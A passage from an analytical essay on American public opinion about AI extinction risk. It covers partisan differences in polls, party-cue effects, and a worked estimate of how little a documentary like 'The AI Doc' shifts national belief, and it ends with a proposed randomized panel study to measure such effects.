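All three gaps shrank slightly. Each round included about 500 Republicans and 650 Democrats, so chance could easily move the gap on regulation by eight or nine points. Some widening is therefore possible, but the results make a rapid split that spring unlikely. The gap on regulation was already large, however, and none of these questions mentions extinction.

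There is better evidence of political sorting on extinction. YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

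Conservatives became no less worried, so this doesn't look like backlash. *The AI Doc*'s run in cinemas can't account for much of it either. Liberals are roughly a quarter of American adults, so a 19-point rise among them means more than 12 million people, over a hundred times the number of cinema tickets the film sold.

A more likely cause is that Trump returned to office in 2025 and made rapid AI development a national priority, which gave liberals who distrust him a new reason to distrust the technology. This is only a guess based on the timing, because AI also became much more capable over those years, and YouGov's article compares two points in time without following the same people.

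AI risk could divide people by party even if the disagreement is mostly technical rather than moral. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down arguments from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, whereas disagreements about AI companionship were more about values. Whether humans are warming the planet is also a question about cause and effect, and Americans divided by party on it.

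### The danger and what to do about it

In the autumn of 2026, pollsters asked about AI more often than ever. Their questions ranged from whether the danger is real to what the government should do, and people who agree about the danger can still disagree about how the government should respond.

| Question | Harris voters, Democrats or liberals | Trump voters, Republicans or conservatives | Gap in points |
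|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Safety should come before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Development should pause (Politico) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

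Politico's poll of 13 to 15 September is the most useful because it asked the same 2,064 adults both kinds of question. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), most of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and most of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that the 17% who thought AI was "almost certain" to be able to wipe everyone out were evenly split between the two candidates' voters.

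Landymore concludes that Americans largely agree about the threat but differ on how to tackle it. The figures support this only weakly, because Harris and Trump voters were 14 points apart on a pause and 10 points apart on the risk, and the difference between those gaps could be due to chance. The split within each group is more convincing evidence. Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by about two to one (58% to 28%), while Trump voters were almost evenly divided (44% to 40%).

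China seems to be a large part of the reason. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Americans in the same poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, and that Trump's voters put particular weight on staying ahead. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries such as China highly important, while Democrats were more likely to say so about environmental harm. Most people in both parties agreed on protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

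Questions about AI's dangers in general can divide Democrats and Republicans more than questions about extinction do. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a 24-point gap between the parties on whether AI's risks are very serious. In another YouGov survey, which asked whether any technology might end the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Democrats in the first survey may have been thinking of jobs, the environment or Trump's allies in Silicon Valley.

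Republicans and Democrats largely agree on some remedies. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. If Republicans are about 30% of adults, more than half of them must support this, even if the remaining 14% of Americans were all Republicans. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, 73% of Republicans put safety before innovation, seven points fewer than Democrats.

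So the parties are beginning to divide over the risk. How much they divide over the remedy depends heavily on which remedy a pollster asks about, and the division seems to grow when the remedy means losing ground to China. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left–right ideology did not shape people's preferences between AI regulations, but they pooled data from seven countries, which could hide a division in America.

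### Neither party owns the issue

Polls conflict on which party would handle AI better. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which they led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a "significant advantage". Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) then had Democrats ahead 42% to 29%. Navigator Research found a smaller Democratic lead, Fox News found voters closely divided, and the Associated Press found that few people thought either party had an advantage.

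The September polls, read in order of publication, could mean that Democrats gained after Trump attacked the "doomers" in the middle of the month, but the changes could equally well come from different samples and questions. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 29% of voters either saw no difference between the parties on AI or had no opinion, compared with 9% on immigration to 22% on corruption for the other six issues. When so many people have no firm answer, a small change in wording can change which party leads.

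Republican voters also hadn't adopted Trump's position on AI. He has pressed for rapid development and dismissed warnings of catastrophe. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. Many couldn't follow his position because they didn't know it. When the pollster asked what Trump cared about most in AI, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and the rest didn't know.

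Many Republican voters didn't follow their party leaders' position on AI, even where they had probably noticed it. *Poll* (2026), a Politico story from May, reports that only 13% of Trump's voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community by 52% to 18%, and even Trump's most committed supporters opposed one by 42% to 25%. A clear and repeated message from party leaders might have more influence on what voters think about extinction, because people can't judge that risk for themselves as they can a data centre next door.

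### Testing party cues

Researchers studying other subjects have found that a party's endorsement can strongly influence opinion. Geoffrey Cohen (2003) described a welfare policy to students and told them which party supported it. The party label affected their views more than whether the policy was generous or strict, and students didn't realise how much it had influenced them. Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman (2018) found that Democrats and Republicans both liked a climate policy better when their own party had proposed it.

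The AI studies described so far mostly leave out party labels. Lundgren and Tallberg's imaginary regulations had no sponsors. Toscano and Stone removed the speakers' names from their quotations, so people could agree with Josh Hawley without knowing that the words came from a Republican senator. That was a good way to find out what people think of the arguments, but the results may not hold when viewers can see the speaker, with a name and party on screen.

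Researchers could fill the gap fairly cheaply. They could describe a bill requiring a licence to train very powerful AI systems, and randomly tell participants that Republican leaders support it, that Democratic leaders support it, or nothing about its supporters. With 500 Republicans reading each version, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of nine points. They should then ask everyone how likely AI is to cause extinction. If Republicans who were told that Democratic leaders support the bill also gave a lower estimate than other Republicans, the label would have changed their view of the risk as well as the bill.

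Whether people accept the evidence on climate change can depend on the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) gave people a scientific statement about rising temperatures along with a proposed solution. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the statement when the solution was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. If people respond to AI risk the same way, those who now disagree about how to address the danger could later disagree about the danger itself.

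### What in a film could act as a party cue

The messenger is the most obvious cue, as Gore showed, so a different messenger can help. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ran a month of online video advertisements in two competitive congressional districts, with speakers chosen to appeal to conservatives, including a retired Air Force general and a former Republican congressman. Republicans' acceptance that climate change is real, harmful and caused by humans rose by several percentage points, even though a backlash might have been expected. The videos were short and shown repeatedly, unlike most documentaries, but the experiment took place in people's ordinary lives.

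The company heads in *The AI Doc* may be poor messengers for everybody, since 74% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in people like them. Still, about half of Americans think the leaders mean their warnings, according to The Express Tribune, while 26% call the warnings marketing. A messenger can also acquire a party label after filming. When *Do You Trust This Computer?* came out in 2018, Elon Musk was famous mainly for cars and rockets. He later spent heavily to elect Trump, so someone who watches his warning today gets a party cue that Chris Paine did not intend.

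A film's choice of villain can also divide viewers by party. Anger at rich technology companies has supporters in both parties, and Hawley's attack on them did well without a name attached. A scene of executives standing beside Trump would make the same point to Democrats but might lose many Republicans. The type of harm a film covers can also seem partisan. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to damage the environment, a gap of 21 points. The gap on privacy was only nine points, with 74% and 65% expecting harm. A director who spent ten minutes on data centres' water use would be choosing the more partisan subject.

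The solution an AI film proposes may be the part most likely to divide viewers by party. To support a treaty with China, Republicans would have to trust both an international agreement and a rival they want to beat. Daniel Roher proposes one at the very end of his film, where it could colour their memory of the rest. Republicans might be more receptive if the treaty were presented as a way to make sure China stops too, with inspectors to check. About eight in ten Americans already support "keeping AI under human control", although that phrase doesn't specify a policy.

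Campaigns have used messengers from both parties before, with mixed results. In 2008, a group founded by Al Gore paid for a television advertisement in which the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the Republican Newt Gingrich agreed that the country had to act on climate change. Three years later, while running for the Republican presidential nomination, Gingrich called his appearance in the advertisement one of the dumbest things he had done in years.

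## How far could one documentary move national opinion? A worked estimate

A film can change its viewers and still leave national opinion almost where it was, as in the hypothetical town where a five-point rise among a tenth of the adults came to half a point overall. The same arithmetic works for the United States, with one more factor for the part of the effect that lasts:

national change in percentage points = share of adults reached × average change among viewers × share of the change that persists

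Suppose a fifth of all adults watch a film, belief in catastrophic AI risk rises by ten points among them, and half of that rise remains three months later. National belief is then 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 = 1 point higher than it would have been without the film.

### The inputs

Some of the inputs for *The AI Doc* are measurements. Others come from studies of different messages, and a few are guesses.

| Input | Value | Status |
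|---|---|---|
| American cinema takings | $1,271,825 | Measured |
| Price of a ticket | $12 | Assumed, close to published averages |
| American adults | 267 million | Measured (official estimate for 2024) |
| Netflix views, first two weeks | At most 4.7 million worldwide | Measured upper limit |
| American share of those views | Half | Assumed |
| Adults watching per view | 1.5 | Assumed |
| Average change among viewers | 6 points | Measured at a live event on AI, assumed for a film |
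| Persistence | 40% | Borrowed from climate films |

The assumed ticket price makes little difference to the estimate of tickets sold. The Numbers' *Domestic Theatrical Market Summary for 2026* puts the average early in the year at $11.31, Porter (2026), in *Streaming top 10s*, uses just under $12, and The Nightly's *What a historic summer box office reveals about massive shifts* gives $12.75 for a standard screening. At these prices, the film sold between 100,000 and 112,000 tickets. The number of adults is the total population minus the number of children in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025).

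The six points matter much more. They measure the rise in the Harvard audience's average estimate of the risk, but the share who put it at 40% or higher rose by a similar amount, so six points is a reasonable proxy for a change in a poll. A film that gives optimists a long section might well have a smaller effect than an hour with Nate Soares.

The 40% persistence assumed here is near the top of the range for climate films. Using the best guess of 25% instead would shrink every result by more than a third.

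### From the cinema run to a national event

Assuming $12 a ticket, about 106,000 people saw *The AI Doc* in American cinemas, or 0.04% of adults. The lasting national change is therefore 0.0004 × 6 × 0.4, or about 0.001 percentage points, which is roughly 2,500 people (one adult in 105,000).

For Netflix, we can estimate only an upper limit on the effect. If half of the 4.7 million views were American and 1.5 adults watched each time, both fairly generous guesses, about 3.5 million American adults saw the film on Netflix in its first two weeks. The lasting change in national opinion would be at most 0.03 points. There is no sign that the film became a late hit, since it was missing from the top ten for 12–18 October, when The Futon Critic listed the tenth-place title at 3.6 million views.

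That week's list does give a count for another warning about AI, *AI Gone Wild*, which had 5.1 million views worldwide in its first week. On the same guesses, that means 3.8 million American adults and, again, about 0.03 points. Netflix counts views by dividing hours watched by running time, which gives *AI Gone Wild* a high count because it lasts only 27 minutes. People watched it for 2.3 million hours, which would count as only 1.3 million views for a film as long as *The AI Doc*.

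Ten million adult viewers would be a clear success for an AI documentary. By the same conversion, the true-crime documentary *The Widower* reached just under nine million American adults in its first week. Ten million viewers would be 3.7% of adults, and the lasting change in national opinion would be 0.09 percentage points, or about 240,000 people.

Some documentaries do far better. *Os 10 filmes mais vistos da Netflix em 2026 até agora* (Cierro, 2026) lists a documentary about a 2022 car crash among Netflix's ten most popular original films of the year up to mid-September, with 65 million views worldwide. An equally popular AI film might reach 49 million American adults and shift national belief by about 0.4 points.

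The largest case is an audience of 40% of adults, or 107 million people. This is close to the share of Americans who watched *The Day After*. Even then, the lasting change would be about one point (0.4 × 6 × 0.4 = 0.96).

| Audience | Share of adults | Low | Main estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Doc* in cinemas (106,000) | 0.04% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| *The AI Doc*, two weeks on Netflix (at most 3.5 million) | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
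| Ten million adults | 3.7% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| As popular as the car-crash film (49 million) | 18% | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 40% of adults (107 million) | 40% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

All changes are in percentage points. The low column uses a three-point change among viewers, of which 10% persists, and the high column uses a 12-point change, of which 50% persists.

The 12 points come from the people at Harvard who had heard only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares found that this group also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Greater confidence might help a new belief last, but the group had only 15 people and nobody questioned them again.

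People who already knew a lot about the subject moved by only three points. An audience with one newcomer for every two of these people would average six points. The ticket buyers for *The AI Doc* probably included a smaller share of newcomers than that, while a film that 40% of the country watched would surely attract a larger one. The effect per viewer may therefore grow with the audience, at least until the audience includes many people who are barely paying attention.

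Three points is also a sensible figure if pre–post results are inflated. The Existential Risk Observatory's study had no comparison group and found roughly twice the effect of the headline experiment, which had one. If the Harvard result is inflated to a similar degree, around half of its six points may come from politeness or from answering the same question twice.

Every column leaves out the possibility that the film reassures as many viewers as it frightens, which is plausible because Peter Diamandis is in it. The true effect could be zero, or viewers could come out less worried.

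The estimate changes 20-fold between the low and high columns, and a thousandfold between the smallest and largest audiences. A campaign that wants to move national opinion would probably gain much more from reaching more viewers than from making the film more persuasive.

### A more cautious figure for policy support

Support for new laws needs a separate calculation, because warnings about nuclear war and the climate usually changed policy views less than other beliefs.

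One starting point is the link that Bullock's team found between perceived risk and support for bans. If the link existed entirely because fear raises support, a warning as strong as the headlines about extinction would raise support by 0.12 standard deviations, or just under five percentage points on an evenly divided question. Fear probably accounts for less than half of the link. If we guess 40%, the increase falls to two points, and if 25% of that persists, the lasting increase is half a point.

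Ten million viewers would then add about 0.02 percentage points to national support for a ban. That is 50,000 adults, or about 115 in each congressional district. If 40% of adults watched, support would rise by 0.2 points. The cinema run would add 0.0002 points.

At Harvard, agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose three points, from 93% to 96%. This is close to the two points in the calculation, but the comparison is loose because almost everybody agreed beforehand and the statement was about a priority rather than a law. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%.

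Two points could easily be too low for a film with one specific demand. Support for a voluntary six-month pause rose by 15 points among the Observatory's participants, and if a quarter of that increase lasted, ten million viewers would raise national support by 0.14 points. Two points could also be too high, and even zero would be defensible, because the 14 papers that looked for an effect of *The Day After* on nuclear policy preferences found none.

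### Why ordinary polls can't see this

Two polls can differ by chance even if opinion hasn't changed. When about half of people hold a belief, the standard error of the difference between two polls, meaning its typical chance variation, is √(0.5/n), where n is the number of people in each poll. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a change that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For that, the real change has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false-alarm rule plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving for n gives:

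n = 3.92 / d²

Here d is the change written as a proportion, so 0.1 percentage points is 0.001.

| National change | People needed in each poll |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |
| 0.001 points | 39 billion |

Detecting the effect of the cinema run would take two polls, each of nearly five times the world's population.

Real polls are somewhat less precise than the formula implies, because pollsters have to give some respondents more weight than others to match the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned 1,320 people in its summer survey, but after weighting, they were about as informative as a simple random sample of 790. The smallest change that two such surveys can reliably detect is about seven points. Even if every adult in America had watched a film that raised belief by six points, and none of the effect had faded, the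 two surveys would have missed the change about one time in three.

Questioning the same people twice makes small changes easier to detect, because most people's opinions in July resemble their opinions in March. In the Annenberg panel, answers to four repeated questions correlated at 0.55 to 0.66 between those months. With a correlation of 0.6, detecting a 0.1-point change would take a panel of about 1.6 million people, instead of two separate polls of 3.9 million each. Nobody has a panel that large, and even if somebody did, a single bad week of AI news could easily move opinion more than the film had.

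### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the film's direct effect on its viewers' opinions. A film could also start conversations, get into the news, add to the effect of earlier films or influence somebody in power. For national opinion to shift by five points, 13.4 million adults would have to change their minds, and the film directly persuades only 240,000 in the ten-million case. The other routes would have to change about 55 times as many minds as the film does directly.

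Suppose each of the ten million viewers tells five people about the film, and this moves each listener by two points. If 40% of that shift persists, conversation would move national opinion by 0.15 points, more than the film's direct effect. But moving it five points this way would take about 164 listeners per viewer, or 1.6 billion conversations, which is six for every adult in the country.

News coverage can reach more people at once. If it carried the film's argument to half of all adults, they would each need a lasting change of almost ten points to bring the total national change to five. Because some of the change would fade, the initial change would have to be about 25 points, twice what the newcomers at Harvard showed after an hour on the subject. Years of coverage might produce that much change, but it would then be hard to credit most of it to the film.

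Repeated exposure has a similar problem, because it would take about 55 films, each with ten million viewers, to reach five points by simple addition. At one a month, that would take more than four and a half years. The addition also works only if the effect remaining three months after each film never fades, and if the fifty-fifth film moves people as much as the first. Even on the generous reading of cultivation research, in which television causes the whole link between viewing and belief, the shift was only about five points.

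Influence on officials might matter most, and it may not show up in public opinion. If a senator watches a film and writes a bill, the law can change without any change in the polls. Officials can also move opinion afterwards, through party cues. If a party's supporters make up 30% of adults, its leaders would have to shift them by about 17 points to change the national figure by five, provided that the other party's supporters didn't move in the opposite direction. Party labels have had large effects in experiments on other policies, so this is easier to imagine than 1.6 billion conversations, although the film would still have to persuade the party's leaders.

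### A study that could measure the effect

Paying a random half of a panel to watch a documentary would separate the film's effect from that of the news, and repeating the same questions later would show how much of the effect lasts. Researchers could recruit 20,000 adults and ask them about the risk of extinction, how worried they are, and several specific policies. They would then randomly choose 10,000 and offer to pay them to watch an AI documentary in a particular week. The other 10,000 would get the same offer for a nature film of equal length, so that both halves had the same reason to feel grateful to the researchers.

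The panel would watch through a player that records viewing. Everyone, including those who ignored the invitation, would answer the same questions again after a week, three months and six months.

Suppose 45% of the people invited to watch the AI film do so, and 5% of the uninvited half watch it anyway. The invitation then raises viewing by 40 percentage points. These invented results show the share of people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction.

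| Time after the film | Invited to AI film | Invited to nature film | Difference | Effect on viewers (difference ÷ 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 37.4% | 35.0% | 2.4 points | 6 points |
| Three months | 38.0% | 37.0% | 1.0 point | 2.5 points |
| Six months | 36.6% | 36.0% | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |

After one week, the effect on the people who watched because of the invitation is six points. After three months it is 2.5 points, or about 42% of the one-week effect, and after six months 25% remains. Over the first three months, belief also rises from 35% to 37% in the nature-film half because of everything else in the news.

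The division gives the right answer only under four assumptions. The invitation must change opinions only by getting people to watch, so it shouldn't mention extinction. It also mustn't put off anyone who would otherwise have seen the film. People in one half mustn't influence people in the other, which is a good reason to recruit only one person per household. The two halves also mustn't lose different kinds of people. If the most frightened viewers stopped answering surveys, the film's effect would look smaller than it was. The Annenberg panel kept 93% of its members from spring to summer, so it should be possible to keep these losses small.

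The result applies to people who watch because they are paid to, not to enthusiasts who would have watched anyway. This makes it useful to campaigners, because a wider release would mostly add people who wouldn't have sought the film out.

Even 20,000 people might be too few. Chance could shift the estimated effect after one week by 3.3 points in either direction, and the one-point difference at three months would be too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 37,000 people in each half, or about 23,000 if the researchers adjusted for everyone's answers from before the film.

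Paying people more to watch might make the study cheaper overall. If the invitation raised viewing by 80 percentage points instead of 40, the same effect on viewers would produce twice the difference between the halves, and the researchers would need only a quarter as many people. About 9,000 in each half would be enough, even without using their earlier answers. But a large payment could make people watch more dutifully than they would at home.

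To measure the effect of conversation as well, the researchers could invite a tenth of the adults in some randomly chosen towns and nobody in others, then survey uninvited people in both groups. If each viewer really did tell five friends about the film, opinion should move among people who never saw it. The study would need many towns, because the expected difference is well under a point.
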